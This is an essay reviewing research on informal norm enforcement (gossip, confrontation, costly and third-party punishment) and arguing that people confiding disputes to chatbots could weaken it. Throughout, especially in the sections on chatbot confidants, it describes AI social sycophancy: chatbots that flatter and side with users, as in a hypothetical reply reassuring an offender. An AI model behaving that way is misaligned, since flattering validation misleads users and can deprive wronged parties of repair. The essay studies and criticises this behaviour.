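# Informal norm enforcement when people take their disputes to agreeable chatbots

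## Informal norm enforcement and the case for concern

Informal norm enforcement is how people hold one another to shared rules without a court, police officer or manager. They object to a breach, talk about it, avoid the person responsible, and expect an apology before things go back to normal. Scholars of law, economics and psychology have long studied how much cooperation depends on these habits. Many people now describe their quarrels to AI chatbots, which tend to agree with the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. If people take their complaints to chatbots that side with them instead of to friends, informal enforcement might weaken.

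Suppose Maya and Tom share a flat and have agreed that whoever cooks will wash up the same evening. Tom keeps leaving his pans in the sink, though he has promised three times to stop. No court will hear the case, so Maya relies on a social norm, a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow partly because others expect it and disapprove of breaches. Here the rule is that flatmates keep their word about shared chores. Tom is the offender, the person who broke the norm, and Maya is the wronged party, the person the breach harmed. Real quarrels are seldom this clear-cut. Maya may have paid her share of the rent late all spring, which would make each of them both an offender and a wronged party.

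Maya usually complains to Tom first. She tells him that she is sick of scrubbing his pans, and he feels uncomfortable for a few minutes. Her rebuke is an informal sanction, a penalty that private individuals impose on someone who breaks a norm. If it works, it leads to repair, which means Tom apologises, makes amends or changes his behaviour. He may do only one of these, since many people start washing up without apologising.

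Maya may also call her sister, because the talk with Tom went badly or because she wants to avoid it. Her sister is a confidant, meaning a friend, relative or colleague to whom someone describes a dispute. She will often take Maya's side, but because she knows Maya, she may also ask whether Maya has ever told Tom plainly how much the pans bother her, or bring up the rent. Tom has confidants too, and one may tell him that ten minutes at the sink is not much to ask.

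Maya and Tom's mutual friends then hear about it and gossip. Gossip here means any talk between people about someone who is absent or unaware of what they say; it need not be malicious or false. It shapes Tom's reputation, which is what others believe about his past conduct and use to decide how to treat him. A friend with a spare room next year may quietly offer it to someone else.

All of this burdens the people who do it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Tom is already free riding on Maya by enjoying a clean kitchen and leaving the work to her. His friends are tempted to free ride on each other in a similar way. Whoever confronts him risks a row and a week of tension, while everyone who ever lives with Tom benefits if he improves. Each friend would therefore rather someone else spoke up, and if they all wait, nobody does. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.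 Enforcement is a collective good, one that people enjoy whether or not they helped to supply it.

Some sanctions burden the punisher much more than others. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, point out that confrontation can stop a breach quickly but invites retaliation, whereas people can gossip about an offender, or avoid him, without facing him. Punishers may also benefit, for example by gaining a reputation for not tolerating bad behaviour. People are therefore tempted, though not overwhelmingly, to leave punishment to others, and the sanctions they can impose most easily consist largely of talk.

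### How complaints form and how neighbours settle them

Most annoyances never become a rebuke. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from harm to open dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming happens when a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, until they came to see the trouble as a disease. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, which requires the person to hold somebody at fault and believe that something could be done about it. A complaint about the weather is therefore not a grievance. Claiming means taking the grievance to the person held responsible and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists only once that person refuses, in whole or in part,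 and stalling counts as refusal. Maya names when she notices that the pans are wearing her down, blames when she decides that Tom is being selfish and not just forgetful, and claims when she says so to his face.

Felstiner and colleagues observed that most grievances drop out early, some because people voice them to intimates and never to the person they hold responsible. Complaints that stop at a confidant are thus much older than chatbots. They also observed that grievances change in conversation. For example, a man who had thought his opponent simply mistaken might talk to a lawyer and come away believing that the opponent acted in bad faith, and the opponent may have no idea that anything has changed. They expected companions and intimates to have this kind of influence too. They also thought that research on these early steps might show that too little conflict surfaces, leaving too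 many wrongs unremedied. In *Naming, blaming, claiming*, an interview with the three scholars forty years later, Hammerslev calls the article one of the most cited in its field and its framework still highly relevant.

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how rural landowners in Shasta County, California, dealt with livestock that strayed onto a neighbour's land. He conducted 73 interviews, mostly in 1982, and searched court records. In "closed range" areas, the law required cattle owners to pay for the damage their animals did, while in "open range" areas it generally did not. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of area they lived in. Yet he found no case in which the difference affected how neighbours settled a dispute. Nearly everyone believed that owners were responsible for their animals, regardless of the law.

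People usually responded to a stray cow by telephoning its owner, who fetched the animal, apologised and thanked the caller. Neighbours put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, so a debt over trampled grass could offset a favour over water or fences. One man who lost six or seven tons of hay to another rancher's cattle turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt. When someone let the account get too far out of balance, the mildest remedy was gossip. One resident told Ellickson that he had deliberately gossiped about a cattleman who was rude when collecting his strays, and that this had led the man to apologise. Harsher measures came next, such as driving the animals somewhere very inconvenient or threatening to shoot them, and a few people did shoot them, although it was a crime. In most years nobody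 in the county filed a lawsuit over stray livestock.

Ellickson attributed this to the neighbours dealing with each other in many ways and expecting to do so for years. Gossip worked because people cared what their neighbours thought. It failed with a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who did not care. Owners of small plots who suffered from his cattle complained about him to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would at least care what other ranchers thought. He did not, and one of the owners eventually sued him. The study is limited by its sample and its setting. Ellickson thought cooperative people were somewhat overrepresented among his interviewees, and rural foothills where some ranching families have lived for generations are an unusually good setting for reputation to work. Two flatmates in a city also deal with each other in many ways, but either can move out.

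### When the confidant is a chatbot

Suppose Maya or Tom opens a chatbot instead of calling anyone. The chatbot has only the user's account of the quarrel, with no record of the late rent unless the user has mentioned it. It has had no contact with the other flatmate and will have no social contact with either of them later. Nothing the user tells it reaches their mutual friends. It is also likely to side with the user. Researchers call this tendency social sycophancy, meaning an AI's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Maya's sister may side with her too, so the concern depends on chatbots differing from people either in how often they agree or in what happens after they do.

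Enforcement can fail when a chatbot reassures the offender. After Maya loses her temper, Tom describes the evening to a chatbot. He mentions his long shifts and her tone of voice, but leaves out the three promises. The chatbot replies that his exhaustion is understandable and that he deserves to be spoken to with respect. Both statements may be true, but Tom now thinks he was in the right, so he doesn't apologise and leaves the pans where they are. Maya has gone through the strain of confronting him and achieved nothing, so she may well not bother next time.

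An agreeable chatbot can also affect enforcement through the wronged party. Maya may type out her complaint, feel understood, and go to bed without raising it with Tom. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, she has named and blamed but not claimed, and this time she has not even told her sister or the friends. Tom faces no consequences, so there is less enforcement. Alternatively, the conversation may convince Maya that the pans show contempt, much as the man in the lawyer's office came to see bad faith. She then asks for more than she would have the day before, or turns down an apology that would once have satisfied her. This may mean more enforcement, but out of proportion to the offence and less likely to end in repair. This second outcome is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people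 blame the other party more.

Researchers have published several closely related concerns. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote in a Science commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), that "sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviors." The commentary accompanied an experimental study in the same issue, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). By social friction, Perry means the discomfort that comes with advice from real people. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She thinks people use this feedback to work out where they stand with others, and the more distorted it is, the less they know how to manage in the real social world.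 Myra Cheng, who led the study, said similarly in an account from Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it very easy to avoid friction with other people, and that some of this friction is productive.

Perry and Cheng are mainly concerned with what the user fails to learn, which in Tom's case is that he is a bad flatmate. The argument about enforcement adds a harm to the people around him, who lose one of their few ways of getting him to change. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, describe another mechanism, which they call norm leakage. Talking to a chatbot takes no effort and has hardly any consequences, so people may pick up habits there and carry them over to one another. Tom could become curt with Maya in this way even if he never told a chatbot about the pans. Norm leakage concerns how people speak to each other,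 while the argument about enforcement concerns who hears about an offence and what they do next.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the case for concern needs six claims to hold.

1. Informal enforcement sustains cooperation. People keep to shared rules partly because others will object, talk or withdraw if they do not, and they would keep to them less if those costs fell away.

2. People take their disputes to chatbots that side with the teller. The habit has to be common, and the siding has to go beyond what a confidant would offer.

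3. Siding reduces repair. Someone who hears that he was right becomes less likely to apologise, make amends or behave differently. Cheng and colleagues found a drop in people's stated willingness to do these things; the premise also needs a drop in what they actually do.

4. Telling the machine displaces telling people. Displacement is the case in which telling a chatbot about a dispute replaces telling a person, as opposed to adding to it. If Maya types at midnight and still rings her sister in the morning, she has displaced nothing. Katherine Atwell, who studies AI sycophancy at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that she sees a huge risk of people defaulting to the models.

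5. The effects add up across a population. A slightly less apologetic Tom is Maya's problem. For the norm itself to weaken, many small changes of this sort have to point the same way, and other people must not make up for them by, say, complaining louder.

6. What is lost is worth having, and nothing replaces it. Gossip can be wrong, and groups can punish people who have done no harm. The argument requires that the enforcement which disappears did more good than harm, and that no other means of keeping people to their word grows up in its place.

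The two routes depend on different premises in this list. Tom's failure to apologise depends mainly on the claim that siding reduces repair. Displacement makes his case worse, since a friend who heard the story might still have persuaded him to apologise. Maya's silence depends almost entirely on displacement. It could happen even if chatbots never changed anyone's opinion about who was right, because feeling that she had talked the matter through would be enough. Both routes also require that informal enforcement sustains cooperation and that the effects add up. The sixth premise, unlike the others, is partly a value judgement. Someone who thinks that gossip mostly hurts the wrong people could accept the other five and welcome the result.

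## Peer disapproval in daily life

The argument's first premise relies on people objecting when someone breaks a norm. Most objections take nothing from the offender, unlike punishments such as a fine or the loss of a place in next year's flat. When Maya tells Tom that she is sick of his pans, he still has his room, his money and his friends. The person objecting usually only has to say a few words and put up with some awkwardness.

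Tom may care about Maya's disapproval for several reasons. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, distinguish guilt, the discomfort of having harmed someone, from shame, the discomfort of having others identify you as the offender. Tom can feel guilty even if nobody finds out. He may also want to stay on good terms with Maya, who could move out or stop doing him favours. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, think this last reason explains the other feelings. They argue that people probably evolved to dislike disapproval because lost trust and partnerships so often follow it. On this view, disapproval is a warning that takes little effort to give. A chatbot that tells Tom he did nothing wrong may ease his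 guilt, but it doesn't stop Maya from moving out.

### What people do when someone breaks a norm

Molho and colleagues recruited 257 adults in the Netherlands in the summer of 2018 and texted them a survey every evening for two weeks. Participants described anything they had seen or heard about that day that they thought was wrong, whether it affected them or someone else. They then said whether they had confronted the offender, avoided the offender, or told someone else about it in the offender's absence. They could report more than one response, or none. The abstract gives a total of 1,507 violations, and the same-day percentages for all violations are based on 1,236 daily reports.

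| Response | Same day, all violations | Same day, when the participant was present | Over the following one to two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 44.1% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Confrontation | 35.4% | 42.6% | 24.9% |
| Avoidance | 34.8% | 37.4% | 27.9% |

People gossip about offenders more often than they confront them, partly because they have more opportunities to gossip. When participants were present and could have spoken up, they confronted offenders about as often as they gossiped. In the following days, they confronted offenders less but kept gossiping.

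The survey item for gossip was broad: "I told someone else about this behavior when the offender was absent." Maya's call to her sister would count, and so would a complaint to a friend who was thinking of living with Tom. Only the complaint to the friend is likely to affect how people treat him, so the 44.1% overstates how much talk reaches anyone who could act on it. The figure is still useful for studying displacement because it covers all the telling that a chatbot might replace, and Molho and colleagues collected it well before people commonly confided in chatbots.

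Victims and onlookers felt about equally inclined to punish an offender, but victims were much more likely to do it, especially by confronting the offender. Molho and colleagues also measured how much participants valued the offender by asking how much money, up to ten euros, they would give up so that the offender could have ten. Participants who valued the offender more felt less like punishing them, but confronted them more often and gossiped about or avoided them less often. This makes sense if the aim is to change the behaviour of someone they will keep dealing with.

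Participants who felt they had more influence over the situation confronted offenders more, while those who felt they had less gossiped and avoided them more. Grave offences also led to more gossip and avoidance and slightly less confrontation. The researchers suggest that someone who has already done something serious may be more likely to retaliate. So Maya is likely to tell Tom directly about the pans, but she would be more likely to tell other people if he had stolen from her or were her landlord. If chatbots mainly replace gossip, people who cannot safely confront an offender, such as a junior employee with a bullying manager, would lose the most.

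Anger went with more punishment of every kind, while disgust went more with gossip and avoidance than with confrontation. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2024) examined similar links among 17,774 people in 56 countries. Anger predicted approval of confrontation better than any other emotion did, but the study measured what people considered appropriate, not what they did.

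Molho and colleagues counted responses to offences but did not measure whether the offenders suffered or behaved better afterwards. They acknowledge that a nightly survey may have made participants notice more offences and step in more often. Two-thirds of the participants were women and most had a degree.

### What people consider an appropriate response

How people respond to a breach depends partly on what others around them would think of the response. Researchers call a norm about how to enforce norms a metanorm. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students. Participants read or watched ten scenarios, including ones in which somebody used up a shared resource, listened to music on headphones at a funeral, or sang in a library. They rated how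 appropriate the behaviour was, and then how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, talk to someone else about the person, avoid the person, or do nothing.

In almost every country, the worse people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they thought it was to sanction it and the less appropriate to let it pass. The average correlation between the rated appropriateness of the behaviour and that of the response was −0.77 for angry remarks, −0.67 for gossip and −0.39 for avoidance. Eriksson and colleagues take this as evidence that people everywhere use all three to express disapproval.

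Countries differed much more over which response was best. Participants in 26 countries rated an angry remark highest, and those in the other 31 rated doing nothing highest. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the highest-rated sanction. Many people, then, think it right to leave small breaches alone, so accounts of informal enforcement should not assume that everyone feels obliged to speak up. Approval of doing nothing did fall as the offence became worse.

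People tended to approve more of gossip in countries where they approved less of physical confrontation and avoidance. The correlation between countries' ratings of gossip and of physical confrontation was −0.72, although the researchers' method of standardising ratings somewhat exaggerates negative correlations. People in richer countries and in countries with more gender equality also tended to rate gossip as more appropriate.

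Eriksson and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Where people come to dislike open punishment, gossip may take its place, since they can still use it to find out whether others share their view of what happened. Gossip may also be safer where social circles overlap less, because the listener is less likely to be close to the offender. Or people may accept gossip mainly as a way of exchanging information, which becomes more useful as a society grows more complex. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and because it was conducted at one point in time, it does not show that any country moved from confrontation to gossip as the country grew richer. If the first explanation is right, however, people in rich countries rely more on talk to enforce norms and would lose more if that talk went to chatbots.

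The scenarios were hypothetical, and most participants lived in cities with universities. Still, in countries where people rated a sanction higher, they also said they used it more often, with a correlation of 0.60 for gossip. Eriksson and colleagues knew of no data from outside the laboratory on which sanctions work best.

People also adjust how they respond to norm violations after seeing how others respond. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 adults in Quebec how they would respond to 17 violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare. For each of 22 new scenarios, participants then guessed how an earlier participant had responded and saw the real answer. The researchers had picked these answers so that each participant saw mostly gossip, mostly avoidance or mostly confrontation.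 Finally, participants responded to the original 17 violations again.

People who had seen mostly gossip became more willing to gossip. The researchers' statistical model estimated that their probability of choosing it rose from 2.55% to 5.97%, compared with an increase of only about one percentage point among people who had seen mostly avoidance or confrontation. Avoidance rose from 1.24% to 2.66% among those who had seen mostly avoidance, and confrontation from 1.00% to 1.64% among those who had seen mostly confrontation. Participants had apparently learned what people do about such breaches, but overall they did not come to think the breaches were any worse.

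This suggests one way small changes could spread, since someone who seldom sees others object may stop objecting. But Désilets and colleagues tested only the opposite direction, by having participants watch people who usually punished. Participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time at the start, and the increases in punishment were small. Of the 314 participants, 293 were women, and none had to confront a real person.

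### Disapproval without a fine

To find out whether disapproval changes behaviour by itself, researchers have to separate it from everything that normally comes with it. Masclet and colleagues did this with a public goods game, a standard test of whether people will pay for something that benefits a whole group. Students in the United States and France played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common account, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but left the group as a whole 0.6 better off, so a player earned most by keeping everything, whatever the others did. If everyone contributed everything, each player finished the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

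The groups played ten rounds without sanctions, ten with them, and ten without them again. During the middle ten, members of some groups could give one another up to ten disapproval points each. These points cost nothing to give and did not reduce the recipient's earnings. In other groups, the giver had to pay for each point, and each point cut the recipient's earnings by 10%.

Disapproval alone raised the average contribution from 6.55 tokens to 8.97, while fines raised it from 6.03 to 11.14. Contributions were about equal under the two systems over the first five rounds with sanctions, but by the last round groups with fines were contributing clearly more. Even so, they earned about the same as groups with disapproval alone, because the fines used up much of the gain. After the researchers removed the sanctions, average contributions fell in all 23 groups.

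Disapproval also worked much better among people who kept meeting. When Masclet and colleagues reshuffled the groups in separate sessions so that no two players met in consecutive rounds, the average contribution with disapproval points was only 4.97 tokens. A player in a fixed group has reason to care what the others think, because the others can respond by contributing less in the next round.

A single critic seems to have had little influence. Players who received more than 15 of the 30 possible disapproval points usually contributed more in the next round, while those who received fewer usually contributed less. Nobody could give more than ten points, so it took at least two people to push a player past 15. With fines, even one point was associated with an increase. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval only when they see some agreement that they have fallen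 short. They are cautious about saying that disapproval caused the increases, because players who received many points had usually contributed little and so had more room to improve. If they are right, Tom may shrug off Maya's complaint until a second person agrees with her.

Because ten rounds is a short time for people to learn whether disapproval has consequences, Sparks and colleagues had 224 Canadian students play a similar game for 40 rounds. Contributions in groups that could express disapproval rose until about the seventh round, then fell. In the last seven rounds, these groups contributed about as much as groups with no sanctions. Even early on, their lead over groups with no sanctions was small enough to be due to chance. Groups with fines contributed 32.9 more tokens per round than the disapproval groups, out of a possible 80.

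The researchers conclude that people learn to ignore disapproval when it has no consequences. This suggests that Maya's complaints to Tom work partly because she and others could do more than complain. It does not imply that Tom will stop listening to her after 40 complaints, because the players in the experiment were anonymous and could not refuse to live with one another next year. But if fewer friends hear about Tom's behaviour, and none of them treats him differently because of it, Maya's direct complaints may gradually lose their effect too. Nobody seems to have tested this outside the laboratory.

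One result in the same experiment points the other way. In some groups, players recorded their disapproval but nobody else saw the ratings. This is a little like complaining to a chatbot, since the complaint never reaches the offender. These groups contributed the most in the early rounds and showed no significant decline later. Sparks and colleagues considered whether venting in private might stop people from retaliating by contributing less. They think chance is more likely, because contributions were high from the first round and only the first few groups in this condition showed the effect.

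### When the confidant disagrees

Disapproval can also come from the person an offender turns to for support. Tom rings a friend to complain about Maya's temper, and the friend says that he was out of line too. The friend risks little more than a moment's irritation from Tom. The remark may affect Tom more than Maya's complaint did, because the friend has no stake in the washing-up and Tom expected him to be on his side. It also gives Tom a second opinion, which may be what makes disapproval work, according to Masclet and colleagues.

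The sanction that a validating chatbot removes most directly is an objection from the user's own friend. If Tom takes his dispute with Maya to one, Maya can still complain to him and to their friends, but he hears agreement instead of his own friend's objection. Maya may then look like the only person who minds.

How much is lost depends on how often confidants say such things, and there is little direct evidence on that. Many friends take the teller's side. *A psychological approach to third-party side-taking in interpersonal conflicts*, a theoretical paper, notes that conflict management research has overlooked side-taking because it assumes that third parties are there to help settle the dispute. The findings of Molho and colleagues suggest opposing guesses about what confidants do. People are more willing to confront someone they value, and most confidants value the teller, but people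 are less willing to confront when the offence harmed someone else.

There is better evidence that confidants can notice what the teller misses. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* examines people's tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. Participants rated strategies such as considering the other person's perspective as more useful for a friend's conflict than for their own (average scores of 3.73 and 3.50). The gap is small, and a friend who sees the other side may still keep quiet about it. In *Navigating (gendered) social worlds*, an interview study of young Canadians, girls described confiding in others about conflicts and trying to see the other side. Interviews like these show that such conversations happen, but not how common they are or who first brings up the other side.

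Research on venting shows that the listener's reply matters. Kristin Behfar, who studied complaints at work, found that the worst thing a listener can do is agree with an angry colleague, according to Fortune's *Why venting at work doesn't help* (2011). The University of Georgia's *Why venting at work just makes you angrier* describes a field study and a laboratory experiment in which complaining about an unfair supervisor prolonged bad feelings, while a co-worker who helped the person see the incident differently eased them. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* likewise found that replies offering a new interpretation reduced distress, particularly in people who had just expressed their deepest emotions. These studies looked mainly at how the person complaining felt, not at whether anyone apologised. A colleague can also help someone see an incident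 differently without telling them that they were at fault.

A chatbot could in principle disagree with a user as a friend might. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), researchers asked young American adults to imagine how chatbots might help them cope with emotions. Some wanted a detached audience that would help them reconsider whether they had contributed to a conflict. They were describing chatbots they would like to have, so their answers do not show how often existing ones prompt users to reconsider.

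## Punishment by victims and bystanders

Some sanctions need more than words. Maya could stop cooking for Tom, though she would then have to eat alone. A friend could refuse him a spare room, but would then have to advertise it. Such sanctions hurt the offender more than a rebuke does, but they also burden the punisher. Informal enforcement therefore depends partly on whether people will accept that burden, including people the offence did not harm.

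### What fines do to free riding

Economists usually study this with the public goods game that Masclet and colleagues used. Suppose three of the four players each contribute all 20 of their tokens to a common account and the fourth contributes nothing. The account pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it, so everyone receives 24. The contributors finish with 24, and the free rider, who kept his 20, finishes with 44. If he had contributed too, all four would have finished with 32. By holding back, he gains 12 tokens and costs each of the others eight.

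In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players see what the others had contributed and then fine them, again by 10% of the round's income per point. The first two points given to any one player cost one token each, and further points cost more. In the example, if each contributor spends one token on a fine, the free rider loses 30% of his 44 tokens and ends with 30.8, which is less than he would have earned by contributing. If one contributor leaves the fining to the other two (the second-order free-rider problem), the free rider ends with 35.2 and still earns more than he would have by contributing.

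The 112 students in the experiment played ten rounds with fines and ten without, some in fixed groups and others in groups that the researchers reshuffled every round. They behaved very differently from players who cared only about money. Such players would not pay for fines in the last round, when there is no future behaviour to improve. Everyone could foresee this, so by the same reasoning nobody would pay for fines in earlier rounds, and nobody would contribute.

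| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without fines, all rounds | With fines, all rounds | Without fines, last round | With fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions rose as soon as fines became available and fell as soon as the researchers removed them, which suggests that the threat of being fined caused much of the change. Players also directed their fines at low contributors. In fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and so lost about two-thirds of the round's income. The effect was larger than Masclet and colleagues found, so the exact figures may not be typical.

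Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline in contributions without fines to people who are willing to contribute when others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. If everyone aims slightly below the average, the average keeps falling, so the decline does not mean that most people are selfish.

Players in fixed groups might have fined people in the hope of getting more out of them later. Fehr and Gächter ruled this out in a second experiment, published in 2002, by telling players they would never meet the same people again. Even so, 84.3% of them paid to punish, according to *Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012). Fehr and Gächter think the main motive is anger at free riders.

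### When the offence harmed someone else

Everyone who paid to fine a free rider in these games had lost money to that person. Third-party punishment comes from someone the offence did not harm, such as a friend who refuses Tom her spare room because of how he treated Maya. It matters because many breaches hurt no single person enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether bystanders would give up something of their own to punish unfair behavior in experiments published in 2004. One player, the dictator, had 100 points and could give up to 50 to a second player, who had none and could not respond. An observer with 50 points could then spend points to punish the dictator, who lost three for every one she spent. Of the 22 observers, about 60% were willing to punish a dictator who gave fewer than 50 points. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent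 14 points on average, so he lost 42.

The researchers also had 24 observers watch a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players could each keep ten points or pass them to the other, who would receive triple. When one player passed the points and the other kept them, 45.8% of observers paid to punish the one who kept them. Only 20.8% punished when both players had kept their points, and they spent much less. The observers judged keeping the points more leniently when both players had done it. A friend who hears about Tom's pans but not Maya's late rent may likewise judge Tom more harshly than a friend who knows about both.

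Victims punished harder than outsiders. In a further experiment with 92 participants, dictators lost about 13.6 points for every ten they withheld when the victim could punish them, but only about 6.2 when an outsider could, so stinginess was still profitable with an outsider. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that this may be because each offender faced only one outsider. Two outsiders punishing at that rate would take about 12.4 points for every ten withheld, making stinginess unprofitable. Similarly, coolness from one friend may not be enough to change Tom's behaviour, but coolness from several might be, provided they do not leave it to one another.

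These observers had an easier task than most friends do, because they knew exactly what each player had done and, since everyone was anonymous, nobody could confront them afterwards. They also stated in advance how they would respond to each possible choice, so they may have felt less anger than people who witness an actual offence.

### Why an unharmed observer would pay

People may punish because they dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to reduce them. This fits the dictator game, where a stingy dictator ended up richer than the observer. It does not explain why some observers punished two players who had both kept their points, since those players already had less than the observer. Another explanation is that people want norms upheld and get angry when someone breaks them. Economists use the term "strong reciprocity" for a willingness to reward cooperation and punish breaches at a net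 loss to oneself.

Punishing may also benefit the punisher later. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) consider how people choose partners when they cannot see who has reason to be honest. Some people do best by being honest, for example because they have lasting relationships in which others return their favours, while other people do better by cheating. The researchers argue that honest people tend to lose less overall by punishing a cheat. The victim may return the favour, which is worth more to someone in a lasting relationship, and honest people tend to have more allies to protect them from retaliation. Punishers are then more likely than others to be trustworthy, so it makes sense to choose them as partners, which gives people a reason to punish.

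In an online experiment by Jordan and colleagues, some participants could pay to punish a player who had refused to share money with someone else. A new player, who knew whether they had punished, then decided how much money to entrust to them. The researchers tripled this amount, and the recipient decided how much to give back. Players entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 percentage points more.

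Punishing became a much weaker signal of trustworthiness when participants could also share money themselves. The proportion who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishers no longer returned more than others. Players entrusted them with only 4 percentage points more, compared with 37 points more for those who had shared. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) similarly found across 24 studies that people would rather cooperate with someone who compensates a victim than with someone who punishes the offender. A friend who wants to look trustworthy may therefore do better to cook Maya dinner than to shun Tom, though dinner would not put any pressure on him.

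Signalling requires an audience, so it cannot directly explain why Fehr and Fischbacher's anonymous observers punished, although they may have brought habits from daily life into the laboratory. A friend who refuses to live with Tom gains a reputation for fairness only among people who know what he did, and may just look unfriendly to everyone else.

### Whether people pay to punish outside the laboratory

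In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher of economics Francesco Guala (2012) accepts that the experiments reveal real motives, but he doubts that people in real communities sustain much cooperation by individually punishing one another when doing so leaves them worse off. He argues that laboratory players often have no other way to show displeasure and that the rules usually protect them from revenge.

Guala searched studies of small societies without police or courts for punishment that leaves the punisher worse off, and found very little outside sexual conflicts. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Only 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, such as broken friendships or the loss of a group member. Physical confrontation occurred in 2%, without serious injury. Hadza foragers in East Africa told another anthropologist that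 they deal with a lazy or stingy person mostly by moving away.

One of Guala's examples is Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Africa who secretly set up his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal to flee. On the way back to camp, the other hunters criticised him behind his back and the younger ones ridiculed him. At a meeting, another senior man quietly told him he could leave if he thought he was too important to stay as an equal. Cephu apologised, and the others took all his meat. Later someone brought food to his family. Cephu suffered a real loss, but no one person had to bear the burden of punishing him, because nearly the whole group acted together.

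Several scholars replied in the same issue as Guala's article. Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and colleagues agreed that people usually act collectively when punishment is more burdensome to carry out, but denied that this removes the burden. Among the Turkana, African herders without a central authority, the community decides whether a man has been a coward in a raid, and men of his own age group then beat him. They spend time and effort and risk friendships, although he did not harm them in particular. Among the Aranda of central Australia, there were two cases in which relatives of executed men killed the young men whom the elders had sent as executioners. Marco Casari, an economist whose historical work Guala had used, reported that somebody in the Italian region he studied had recently cut down 1,800 young grapevines overnight. This is weaker evidence, because the culprits in such cases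 generally remain unknown and their motives are hard to establish.

The replies show that Guala went too far if he meant that punishers in small societies never bear serious costs. His narrower point still holds, because even his critics' best examples involve groups deciding together. That point barely weakens the claim that informal enforcement sustains cooperation. Guala thinks that criticism, gossip, ostracism and joint punishment do the most to sustain it, and he stresses that they depend on information circulating freely.

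Modern cities are a harder test, because strangers who intervene can expect little in return. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis staged 300 norm breaches in the main underground station in Athens in 2011. Their team either dropped litter or blocked the left side of an escalator, where passengers in a hurry walk. Bystanders punished 35 of the 300 breaches, or 11.7%. The rate was 4% for littering and 19.3% for blocking the escalator. In the escalator cases, the person blocking the way ignored the first request, and the researchers counted only people who insisted.

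Athenians are not unusually reluctant to punish. In an earlier laboratory experiment in the city, 88.6% of participants paid to punish someone. That rate is not directly comparable with the passengers' rate, since laboratory players have several rounds in which to punish and each passenger had one brief opportunity. Still, the gap is large. In surveys, people said they kept quiet mainly because they feared retaliation. More people said that littering bothered them, but they also thought a litterer was more likely to retaliate. Molho and colleagues likewise found that people in the Netherlands confronted offenders much less often when one stranger had wronged another.

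In a later study by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach, bystanders were no more likely to respond to someone who threw away a whole bag of rubbish than to someone who threw away a coffee cup, according to the German science news service idw. Fehr and Gächter's players, however, had punished larger breaches more. Joël Berger and Debra Hevenstone ran another littering experiment in New York, Bern and Zürich. Passers-by sometimes stepped in, but seldom where the place was already dirty, according to The Psychologist. Bystanders may therefore do least to enforce a norm where it has already begun to weaken.

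None of these studies tested what people do about an offence they have only heard about. The laboratory observers received an accurate record, and the passengers in Athens saw the litter fall. Tom's friends rarely visit the kitchen where his pans are, so they depend on what Maya or Tom tells them. They may also hesitate to act on one person's word. In another reply to Guala, the commentators review experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People accepted lower offers when they did not know how large the sum was, apparently giving the proposer the benefit of the doubt.

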